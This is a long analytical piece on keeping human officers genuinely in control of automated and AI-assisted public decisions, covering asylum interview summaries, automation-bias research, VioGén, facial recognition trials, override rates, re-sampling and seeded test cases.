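An officer can check a risk score against the file. If a language model has summarised the file, the officer may only be able to check the summary against the original documents, which it was supposed to save time reading. Johari (2026) argues that the British Home Office's asylum tool reconstructs an applicant's account instead of retrieving it, and that it does not mark where the new text departs from the interview.

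Suppose an applicant says on page 6 of a transcript that the police arrested him in March, and on page 31 corrects this to May. A summary that mentions only March makes him seem to contradict his court papers. If the officer checks the date against page 6, the page appears to confirm it. The officer has to read as far as page 31 to find the correction.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the pilot saved an estimated 23 minutes per case. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and staff who received summaries reviewed the transcripts in 32% less time, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Staff recorded the times themselves, on 334 cases with summaries and 95 without.

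Staff could have saved the 23 minutes either by reading the full transcript faster or by skipping pages. Some said that the summary refreshed their memory and pointed them to the basis of the claim, which could speed up a full reading, but the evaluation does not report how much of each transcript they read.

Quality reviewers found a similar share of sound decisions with and without summaries. This is only mildly reassuring, because specialists had already removed the faulty 9% of summaries. The often-quoted finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the remaining summaries is also weak evidence, because the survey had 26 usable responses and 23% of them is about six people.

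All asylum caseworkers received the tool in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group based on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. Specialists no longer checked every summary first. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that they had checked 203 summaries since the rollout and failed 45, or 22%. This is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because a summary can now fail for being of little use as an introduction to the case. Specialists also mark whether a summary left out the most important facts, but a bad mark on that question alone cannot fail it.

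The Home Office has not published the total number of summaries. Illingworth estimates about 70,000 in four months, based on the department's average monthly caseload, and the specialists checked roughly 0.3% of these. If 22% of all the summaries had similar faults, more than 15,000 would be faulty. Caseworkers sent seven reports to the inbox for faulty summaries. The estimate is rough and people seldom use voluntary inboxes, but seven reports cannot show that officers are catching the errors.

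Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) quotes a Home Office statement repeating that the tools only assist caseworkers and saying that the department had committed to publishing updated evaluations. Ministers say that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and a monthly quality check covers whether they do. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports from a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group that the Home Office does not share the summaries with applicants, so applicants cannot correct faulty ones.

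Many of these officers are also new to the work. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report on the second half of 2025, found that staff who left typically did so after about 11 months. In a survey of decision-makers, 44% said they had received no mentoring. Allegheny's workers had learned to judge a report before they saw a score, but an asylum caseworker who starts today may never work without summaries.

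Page references would help an officer go straight from a statement in the summary to the applicant's own words. The Home Office left them out of the pilot version to keep the tool simple, and some staff said this reduced the time they saved. But an officer can't use references to find what the summary left out, so they have to read everything the person said about any fact that could decide the claim. For a refusal, that will often mean the whole transcript. Short statements need no summary, so the form could show Duarte's two lines about her payday word for word.

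### When the system drafts the decision

A letter drafted by a language model can hide the lack of reasons better than a pasted calculation. The model might write in Duarte's refusal, "We have carefully considered what you told us about your payday", even though nobody has considered it. The letter then seems to contain the officer's reasoning, and the officer may feel that the thinking is already done.

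The inspector found that British asylum staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, although the Home Office did not permit Copilot for this work. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. An agency that allows AI drafting could have the officer first enter the outcome and two or three sentences of reasons, which the model then turns into a letter. The officer then only has to check that the letter matches the reasons, which is much easier than reading a persuasive draft and working out whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

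### Training officers on known failures

After three hours of training, Douglas County's staff were still unsure what the score contained, and a longer lecture might not have helped. Training can instead start with a list of mistakes the system has made, drawn from officers' reasons for overrides, successful objections and the analysts' checks. Part of the list for Duarte's agency might look like this.

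| Known failure | Practice file | What the officer practises |
|---|---|---|
| A wage counts in the wrong month | Two wages in July and a note about the payday | Finding the month each wage covers and applying the rule on misleading income |
| A failed data feed appears as zero | No earnings on the register, but recent payslips | Treating an unexpected zero as missing data |
| Staff read a score as a finding | A high risk score and a file in perfect order | Naming the evidence for a refusal, or admitting there is none |
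| A summary leaves out a correction | A letter that corrects an earlier date on its third page | Reading the original text on every disputed fact |

Each practice file with a wrong output needs to be paired with a similar file whose output is correct. For example, a claimant with two wages in July may really have two jobs. Without such pairs, officers would learn to reject every recommendation that involves two wages.

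Training could take two days. On the first morning, officers decide ten files without seeing the system's output and write down their reasons. They then open the system's recommendations for the same files and explain every difference. In the afternoon, they trace where the system got its data and restate each score as a number of claims in 100. They spend the second day on the paired files.

To find out whether the training worked, the agency can choose 80 officers, train a random 40 first and give all 80 the same test. Each officer judges 20 closed files that were not part of the training, six with wrong outputs and 14 with correct ones. An officer has to give the right reason for rejecting an output, because a lucky guess shows no understanding. The results might be as follows.

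| | Untrained officers | Trained officers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 96 of 240 (40%) | 168 of 240 (70%) |
| Correct outputs rejected | 28 of 560 (5%) | 56 of 560 (10%) |

The course made officers more suspicious of the system's refusals as well as better at spotting wrong ones, which the first row alone does not show. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. Trained officers would stop 30 more of the wrong refusals, but they would also overturn 45 more of the 900 correct ones. The agency might accept that, since a wrongful refusal can make somebody lose their home, but it should know that the course has both effects.

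The test should also include errors that the course did not cover. Suppose three of the six wrong outputs contain errors from the course and three contain new ones, and trained officers reject 95% of the familiar errors but only 45% of the new ones. They would have learned to recognise the errors they were taught, but would be hardly better than untrained colleagues at comparing an output with the file. More practice on files without outputs might help. Until it does, the agency should send every officer a notice and a practice file whenever analysts confirm a new fault, because most officers will not find it on their own.

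## Setting caseload and order of work so that the decision stays with the officer

Training on known failures is of little use to an officer who has three minutes for a file that takes 12 to read. Agencies rarely plan this, but the time per file usually shrinks over several years through choices that each seem reasonable. Eventually the agency reaches *de facto delegation*, in which officers formally decide but the system's output settles nearly every case.

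### How the decision passes to the system

A hypothetical office pays a grant towards winter heating. It receives 1,440 applications a day and has 48 officers, each with six hours a day for casework, so they can spend 12 minutes on each application. The office then introduces a system that recommends an outcome for every application and is right 98% of the time.

An officer who keeps reading every file in full gets through 30 a day and finds about three errors a week, or one for every ten hours of checking. If the officer skips a check, usually nothing happens, because the output was probably right and a wrongly refused applicant may never object. Officers therefore learn from experience that checking is seldom worth the effort.

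When a manager's weekly report counts closed files, officers who spend six minutes on a file close twice as many as those who spend 12, and nobody counts the errors either group missed. Agreeing with the system may take one click, while disagreeing requires a written justification, as it did for Polish job-centre advisers. According to the EDPS, targets for the number of debt notices in Australia's Robodebt programme also discouraged staff from reviewing the notices properly.

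Officers who rarely work out an entitlement themselves become slower and less confident at it, which gives them another reason to accept the system's answer. Bainbridge warned of this loss of skill among industrial operators, but there is little direct evidence from public offices. New recruits have never decided an application without a recommendation. They learn from colleagues who mostly approve what the system recommends, and come to think a normal decision is one that matches its output. Managers then see from the time records that review is quick, and stop replacing people who leave.

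| | Officers | Files per officer per day | Minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system | 48 | 30 | 12 |
| After two years | 24 | 60 | 6 |
| After four years | 12 | 120 | 3 |

A conscientious officer can return to reading files properly until the posts are cut. After that, an officer who spends 12 minutes on each file will not get to 90 of the day's 120.

This sequence is a reconstruction, and the evidence covers only parts of it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make this reliance a rational response to the job. If so, reminding officers to be careful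 will change little while the targets stay the same.

### Quasi-automation and the person who takes the blame

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term *quasi-automation* for processes in which people rubber-stamp otherwise fully automated decisions. One example is border police who search passengers picked out by software that analyses booking records. The police can in theory ignore a recommendation, but Wagner thinks it very unlikely that they do, partly because police forces use the result of each search to test and adjust the software. Wagner bases this view partly on conversations with people who know the work. Wagner also cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. That figure describes ordinary border checks, so it gives only a rough idea of how long police have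 to consider a computer's recommendation.

Wagner suggests seven signs of quasi-automation. The person has little time, has few qualifications, gets little support, has incomplete information, carries heavy liability for mistakes, has to adapt to the system, or almost never disagrees with it. The heating office has an obvious problem with time, even if its officers are well qualified and can open every document. The list sets no thresholds, so an agency cannot use it to calculate a minimum review time.

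Rare disagreement is also hard to interpret, because an officer who agrees with an accurate system may simply be right. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether they judged the risk themselves.

People with little control over a system can still take the blame when it fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of the system. Elish applies the comparison to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant during its partial meltdown in 1979. They shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much cooling water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank,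 and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, and the accident began when one of them clogged. Early news coverage nevertheless concentrated on human error.

At the heating office, a wrong refusal carries the name of an officer who had three minutes to read the file. Investigators who consider only why she missed a payslip will probably recommend more training. If the office stores each officer's daily caseload alongside the decisions, investigators can also see that she had 120 files that day. Wagner points to EU aviation rules as a model that focuses less on blame. Under these rules, organisations should not punish front-line staff for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but they need not tolerate gross negligence.

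### Automation bias in a flight simulator

People can rely too much on a computer even when the correct information is on the same screen. Research on this tendency, called automation bias, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks undeclared wages that triggered no alert. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when an officer refuses Duarte's claim while her note about the payday is open on the screen.

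In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, as if flying an aircraft, while also watching gauges and a map. Half of the students had a computer aid that told them when to respond to an event. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always right, and that the aid was reliable but not perfect. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka gives the average results in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

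| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | Does not apply |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved performance overall, so total accuracy alone would not have revealed that it also led students to miss events that unaided students almost always noticed. Students with the aid followed most of its wrong instructions, even though they estimated on average that only 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

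Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They could have checked five other indicators of fire, and said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough evidence to act on. The EDPS cites a 2023 study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

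### Whether officials defer in the same way

Experiments on administrative decisions have found less automatic deference. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it matched a stereotype? |
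|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show the same pattern. However, they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

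These experiments are a narrow test of automation bias. They compare reliance on algorithms with reliance on human experts, so they will show no difference if people rely too much on both equally. Participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them and no queue of other cases, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what an officer does with the hundredth file of the day, when the evidence is in an attachment that takes two minutes to open.

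Other studies suggest that officials accept advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found that Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Child-protection workers in the field experiment *Better Together?* did not mechanically follow an algorithm's predictions. EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who showed no preference for a fair system's recommendations over an unfair one's. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had told them to.

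People who accept only some of an algorithm's outputs do not necessarily reject the right ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. In a benefits office, the most dangerous output may be a wrong refusal that fits what the officer already suspects about the claimant.

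### Twelve officers and 1,440 outputs

Before choosing a remedy, an agency should calculate how many files its officers can actually judge. After four years, the heating office has these figures:

- 12 officers × 6 hours × 60 minutes = 4,320 minutes of casework a day
- 4,320 minutes ÷ 1,440 outputs = 3 minutes for each output
- 4,320 minutes ÷ 12 minutes for a proper review = 360 outputs, or 25%

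The six hours should exclude meetings, breaks and training. The agency can measure how long a proper review takes by timing experienced officers as they decide a sample of files without the system's output. If it instead times officers who are already skimming, it will conclude that three minutes is enough.

Officers who cannot check everything will develop their own ways of coping. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with expertise in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or the system's known weaknesses, but some just chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. An agency that lets its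 officers decide what to check may end up with the same mix of approaches.

It has four main ways to close the gap. The first is to hire more staff. The heating office would need 48 officers to read everything, 36 more than it has.

The office could also reduce the number of outputs. If the grant ran for two years instead of one, it might receive half as many applications, and 24 officers could read them all. Simpler rules might shorten each review.

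An agency could also select files by risk. Suppose that 288 of the 1,440 daily outputs are refusals or reduced awards. Officers can read all of these in 3,456 minutes, which leaves time for 72 full grants chosen at random. If the system's 29 or so daily errors are mostly wrongful refusals, officers will see most of them, and reading the random grants helps test that assumption.

If the law allows it, the other 1,080 grants then take effect without an officer, so the office has automated them and should say so. Openly automating some decisions is the fourth option, and it is much safer for grants than for refusals. Suppose the office also automated refusals, and half of the 29 people wrongly refused each day objected. Even if officers corrected all of those cases, 14 or 15 people a day would still go without the grant.

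Strong appeal rights would reduce that number. The letter could state plainly that a computer made the decision and list the facts it used, and applicants could object by telephone. An officer would then decide the case afresh within a few days, and any existing payments would continue until then. The agency also has to include the staff time for these arrangements in its calculation.

People may be better off if a decision is openly automated than if an officer reviews it for three minutes. An officer in a hurry catches few errors, and signing off on the decision can deprive the person of the rights that apply to automated decisions. The EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to arrange oversight accordingly.

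### What each remedy costs in time

Suppose the heating office selects files by risk, so its 12 officers read 360 a day. Any further safeguard must fit into the same 4,320 minutes a day or require extra staff. The times per file below are illustrative.

| Remedy | Assumption | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the output | 3 extra minutes on each of 360 files | 1,080 minutes, or three officers |
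| Two independent officers | A second 12-minute reading of all 288 refusals and reduced awards | 3,456 minutes, or nearly ten officers |
| Caseload limit | At most 30 files per officer | No extra minutes, but files above 360 wait |
| Rotation | One day in ten without the system, at 20 minutes per file instead of 12 | About 14 fewer files |
| Interface changes | Documents first, no preselected answer | Very little once the software is ready |

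### Judging the file before seeing the output

The officer first opens the documents with the software's recommendation hidden, then records a provisional outcome and a one-line reason. The software shows its recommendation only after that. If the two differ, the officer goes back to the file and explains the final choice. Summaries and draft letters also have to stay hidden at first, since they can reveal the recommendation or shape the officer's view of the facts.

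EDPS recommends that auditors consider this order, in which staff judge a case before seeing the system's output, and notes that some radiology departments already encourage it. The reasoning is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from public administration. The Douglas County caseworkers made a provisional decision before they opened the risk score and seldom changed their minds afterwards. This is consistent with the idea that judging first keeps the decision with staff, but no team saw the score first, so the study cannot show that the order made the difference.

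Selecting files by risk makes it harder to hide the system's recommendation from officers. If they received only recommended refusals, they would know it before opening a file. In the heating office, 288 of the 360 files are refusals or reduced awards, so an officer who always guessed that the system had recommended against a full grant would be right four times in five. Adding full grants would make guessing harder, but reviewing another 72 at 15 minutes each would occupy three more officers. Judging first also does not remove an officer's own prejudices, which can affect the provisional decision just as easily.

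### Two officers who decide separately

The EDPS distinguishes two forms of the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks a decision. The second officer can review the first officer's decision, or each can judge the file without knowing the other's view. The first arrangement is easier to organise, but it gives the second officer two conclusions to rely on, the system's and a colleague's.

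Adding a second person may not reduce errors. Skitka's second experiment used the same simulator with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring events, but only one pressed the buttons, while the other also worked through multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind than the students working alone. Because each pair shared one task and one screen, we cannot infer from this result how two officers would do if each decided the whole case separately.

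In theory, separate decisions by two officers could help a great deal. Suppose each officer catches 70% of wrong refusals and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, like the trained officers in the earlier example. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 9% of the wrong refusals, compared with 30% for one officer. At least one would also reject 19% of the correct refusals, or about 49 a day in the heating office, and somebody would have to settle those cases. The real gain would probably be smaller, because officers with the same training tend to find the same files difficult.

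Few agencies would have enough staff to do this for every refusal. The heating office could instead choose the 30 cases a day in which a mistake would do the most harm, such as refusals to people with serious illnesses. Reading these a second time would take 360 minutes, or one officer's day, plus time to settle disagreements.

### Caseload limits and rotation

A limit of 30 files a day protects the 12 minutes for each file only if the agency also decides what to do with files over the limit. On a day with 450 files to review, 90 have to wait. Managers can bring in trained staff from elsewhere or tell applicants about the delay, but the system must not send the waiting refusals automatically. Targets need to change as well, because an officer with a limit of 30 files will still hurry if there is a bonus for closing 60.

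The evidence for a daily caseload limit is indirect. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, citing aviation research that time pressure can worsen automation bias. No trial seems to have established how many benefit files an officer can judge well in a day. An agency could base its first limit on the measured review time and lower it if quality falls in the afternoon.

Rotation might preserve skills that officers would otherwise lose. One day in every ten, each officer would decide applications without the system, working out the entitlement from the documents. At 20 minutes per file, an officer would complete 18 that day instead of 30. This would reduce the team's average daily capacity by about 4%. Aviation Today suggests, from experience rather than a test, that pilots who regularly switch off the automation to practise are probably better at monitoring it. EDPS mentions rotation,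 but mainly as a way to keep auditors and review panels impartial.

### Changing the screen

Changes to the interface are easy to make, but they may not reduce errors. In Skitka's second experiment, some students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and it made no difference to their errors. Telling students during training that they had to verify the instructions did not significantly help either. Training that explained errors of omission and commission reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert.

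An "Are you sure?" pop-up is therefore unlikely to help the heating office much. Changing what officers see and do would be more useful. The screen could open on the applicant's documents, and the buttons for granting and refusing could be the same size and colour. The EDPS warns that even the colours of a display can lead people to accept an output hastily. An agency would still have to test such changes on its own staff.

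A better interface can also make the work less tedious. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and were not sure that their feedback changed anything. A new filter made the work more stimulating by letting them choose which conversations to concentrate on. They also valued a feature for sharing examples with each other.

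They still doubted that their feedback mattered, and the new screens could do little about that, since the university had used the feedback to update the assistant only once. Tutoring statistics is very different from deciding benefits, but officers may well feel the same if their reasons for overrides go into a database and they never hear what came of them. At the heating office, an analyst could spend ten minutes a week telling the 12 officers which faults the engineers had fixed because of the officers' notes. That would take 120 minutes of officers' time a week, as much as ten files take.

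## Measuring whether officers are still deciding

Officers may have enough time, a good screen and full authority, and still approve whatever the system recommends. To check for this, managers usually look first at the override rate, the share of outputs that officers depart from. The software already records it, so collecting it takes almost no extra work, but managers cannot tell from the rate alone whether officers are deciding.

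### What the override rate leaves out

The 12 officers at the heating office together read 360 files a day, mostly refusals, and these files contain most of the system's 29 or so daily errors. Over 28 working days, the officers read about 10,000 outputs, of which 800 are wrong. If they override 200 of these outputs, they catch only 25% of the errors, even if every override corrects one.

They may have done much worse. If an application can only be granted or refused, overriding a correct output creates a new error.

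| Wrong outputs | Overrides | Overrides that correct an error | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 (2%) | 200 | 600 (6%) |
| 800 | 200 (2%) | 100 | 800 (8%) |
| 800 | 200 (2%) | 50 | 900 (9%) |
| 50 | 50 (0.5%) | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, officers remove 100 errors and add 100, so the final error rate is still 8%. The number of wrong decisions equals the number of wrong outputs, minus the overrides that correct an error, plus the overrides that introduce one. Review therefore lowers the total only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the last row, the officers do their job perfectly, even though the override rate is only a quarter as high.

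If a manager sets a target override rate of 5%, officers will probably meet it by making whichever overrides are easiest to justify. The rate is more useful as a warning. If it drops from 2% to 0.5% in the month after the office cuts staff, and nothing about the system or the applications has changed, officers have probably stopped reading the files.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

Since 2007, VioGén has covered women in Spain who report violence by a partner or former partner. Police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) examined a version in which an officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software added up their weights and assigned one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme", which determined how much police protection the woman received. Officers could raise the level but not lower it.

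Eticas, which specialises in auditing algorithms, concluded that VioGén was in practice an automated system with "minimal and inconsistent human oversight". It reported that officers left the risk level unchanged 95% of the time, a figure it took from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it itself.

That may be true, but the 95% does not establish it. If the software rated 4% of women too low, officers who raised only those ratings would agree with it in 96% of cases. Because officers could not lower a rating, the 95% also includes any cases in which they thought the rating was too high.

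Eticas offered the Interior Ministry a free, confidential audit, but the ministry refused it access to the data. Eticas therefore worked from outside for seven months with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors. They interviewed two representatives of the foundation and 31 women who had gone through the system, and surveyed seven lawyers. They also analysed public judicial records on 126 women who were killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 after going to the police. Of these women, 71 had no protection order and 55 had one. Judges also influenced these outcomes, so the records cannot show whether the software, an officer or a court misjudged the danger.

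More than 80% of the women interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. Many women report violence straight after it happens, and one of those interviewed had an anxiety attack while answering. The form accepted only yes or no, so officers had to interpret unclear answers. Like the Polish job-centre advisers, they may have used their judgement while entering the data. An agreement rate does not capture judgement used at that stage.

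*Victims denounce failures in VioGén, the algorithm against gender violence* (elDiario.es, 2022) reports the ministry's reply that the audit lacked academic rigour because it relied on 31 interviews, when police had carried out more than five million assessments. The ministry denied that the questionnaire had problems and said VioGén supports an expert police assessment that also considers other factors. The criticism of the sample is fair, and Eticas itself said that its interviews were not representative. But the ministry had the five million assessments, and could have asked specialists to rate a few hundred without seeing the software's risk level, then compared the results.

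The ministry has since replaced the system with VioGén 2, which came into use in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy in *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). The protocol removes the "not appreciated" risk level and leaves four others, according to the trade union CCOO. About 45% of active cases had the "not appreciated" rating in 2021. Victims' organisations had objected to low ratings because reporting an abuser is itself dangerous, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. The 95% figure predates these changes, so it does not show how officers use the new system.

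### Facial recognition in London

In London, police could check within minutes whether officers had been right to accept a facial recognition match. The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019) observed the last six tests from start to finish and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and the system raised an alert when the similarity score reached 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Officers then compared the two pictures and decided, on the balance of probability, whether they showed the same person. If they thought so, colleagues tried to stop the person and check their identity.

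| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Eligible for analysis | 42 |
| Officers rejected the match | 16 |
| Officers judged the match credible | 26 |
| – they lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| – the identity check showed a wrong match | 14 |
| – the identity check confirmed the match | 8 |

Officers judged 62% of the alerts credible, about three times the 19% that identity checks confirmed. If all four people lost in the crowd had been on the watchlist, the officers would still have accepted more than twice as many alerts as were correct.

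Officers were supposed to accept a match only if it was more likely than not to be correct, yet 14 of the 22 people they stopped were not the person on the watchlist. A manager who saw only that officers had rejected 38% of alerts might still have thought they were examining the alerts closely.

The officers' judgement seems to have improved with practice. They accepted the first seven eligible alerts, six of which were wrong, and did not reject any until midway through the third observed trial. From then on they rejected 16 of 35, and seven of the 15 people they stopped were correct matches. Fussey and Murray noticed that the officers grew more confident, but the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed between trials.

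They also observed a "presumption to intervene". Officers sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while still deliberating, and each time those colleagues tried to stop the person. In the final trial, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices, which also showed possible matches below the 0.55 threshold. These officers made the decisive choice in five stops, mostly while the control room was still considering the match, and two of the five were correct.

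The Metropolitan Police now uses a threshold of at least 0.6, and typically 0.64, for live facial recognition, according to its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The court held that the force's policy complied with human rights law. SE Londoner reports from deployment records that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% to 0.56% between 2020 and 2025.

These figures mainly describe the system, and there is much less evidence about the officers. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the system raised ten false alerts in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Even if officers rejected all four alerts, four out of ten is compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere between about 17% and 69%.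 Eight of the ten people were black, an imbalance the force described as not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. SE Londoner describes a case in which officers held a man for 30 minutes and threatened him with arrest, although he had shown them several identity documents.

The force reports its false alerts as 0.0003% of all faces scanned. British Transport Police had the same rate in a pilot at London stations, with one false alert from more than 330,000 faces. But the pilot produced no correct alerts, as Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) points out, so every alert was false. Officers need to know how often an alert is wrong, which the rate per face does not measure.

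Because only 0.56% of alerts are false, an officer who accepted every one would be right more than 99% of the time. Real cases therefore give the force very few chances to find out whether its officers would notice a wrong match.

### Deciding a random sample again

Benefits offices cannot verify a claim with a fingerprint scanner, so the most direct way to find out which outputs were wrong is to have experienced officers decide a random sample of files again without seeing the system's output.

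Each month, an analyst at the heating office could draw 400 files from the 10,000 that officers have read. A clerk would remove the recommendation, the draft letter and the first officer's decision, and experienced officers from another team would decide the cases again. If their answer differed from the system's output or the first officer's decision, a senior officer would decide which was right, without knowing who or what produced each answer.

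Suppose the output turns out to be wrong in 32 of the 400 files, and the first officer had corrected eight of them. The detection rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 42%. The same sample also shows how often officers overrode correct outputs. At 12 minutes per file, the fresh decisions take 80 hours, or about 13 officer-days, plus the time to settle disagreements.

The second officer's decision can also be wrong, for instance if the whole office follows guidance that misstates the law. Some files also have two defensible answers. The office can estimate how many by having two experienced officers separately decide the same 50 files. If they disagree about three, a few disagreements with the first officer don't prove that officer was careless. The first officer may also have learned something by telephone, which the second can take into account only if the file contains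 a note of it.

The EDPS checklist of May 2026 suggests sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10%, with different outcomes included. The number of files matters more than the percentage. At the heating office, 10% would mean 1,000 files and 200 hours of work. An office with 300 decisions would review only 30 files, which would contain two or three wrong outputs at the same error rate.

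### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has the same difficulty as the London police, because screeners may work for years without seeing a bomb in a bag. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Some systems can also show an image of an entirely fictional bag.

The screener works as usual and presses a button when they notice a threat. If the threat is artificial, the software displays a message and removes the threat so that the screener can examine the real bag again. The software also displays a message if the screener misses an artificial threat. It records each hit and miss, and supervisors use the results to choose further training.

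The method is a good model for public offices because the right answer is known in advance and the test takes place during ordinary work. Screeners get feedback within seconds, and nobody searches or accuses a passenger because of an artificial gun.

The method also has weaknesses that would remain if an office used it. Screeners can learn to recognise images that recur, so the library needs regular additions. Screeners who score highly can find the kinds of threat in the library, but not necessarily new ones. Laboratory research on visual search has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. The tests make threats more common, which may keep screeners alert but may also make detection look better than it would be without the tests.

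A benefit file is harder to fake than an X-ray image. The payslips, bank statements and form have to agree, except where the test requires a conflict, and lawyers may have to confirm that the planted output is wrong.

### A seeded test at the heating office

A seeded case is a test case with a known wrong output, placed among real ones. Suppose the heating office plants 60 over a month, five for each officer, and the officers find 15, or 25%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 16% to 37%.

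The result is precise enough to rule out that officers catch most errors, but not to show whether a rate of 30% next month would be an improvement. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the office would need about 290 seeded cases. The interval of 16% to 37% also assumes that the 60 results are independent. The uncertainty is greater if all the cases contain the same kind of error, or if a few officers found nearly all of the 15 errors caught.

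The office should not use the test to rank individual officers. An officer who catches 25% of errors in the long run has a 24% chance of missing all five errors in a test. Among 12 such officers, about three would score zero by chance.

Some planted files need correct outputs, as do some of the practice files used in training. Otherwise, officers who learned to spot a planted file would know that its output was wrong. The errors in the other planted files should vary in kind and difficulty, in roughly the proportions found in the re-decided sample.

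Regulators recommend such tests. The EDPS checklist includes running regular "anomaly injections" and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided the tests do not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. ICO's *Human review* suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful.

To keep seeded cases from affecting real people, the heating office could follow these rules:

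1. Staff never plant a wrong output on a live application. They invent an applicant or adapt a closed file, changing everything that could identify the person.
2. Each test file carries a marker that officers cannot see. The software uses it to block payments, letters and transfers to other agencies.
3. Before the first test, engineers send several marked files through the whole process and confirm that nothing leaves the office.
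4. The test team answers any telephone number or email address in the file, so that an officer who makes enquiries does not disturb a stranger.
5. As soon as the officer decides, the screen reveals the test and explains the error. The software then removes the file from the caseload, the official statistics and any data that engineers use to retrain the system.
6. At the end of each day, a named person checks that every planted file has been accounted for.

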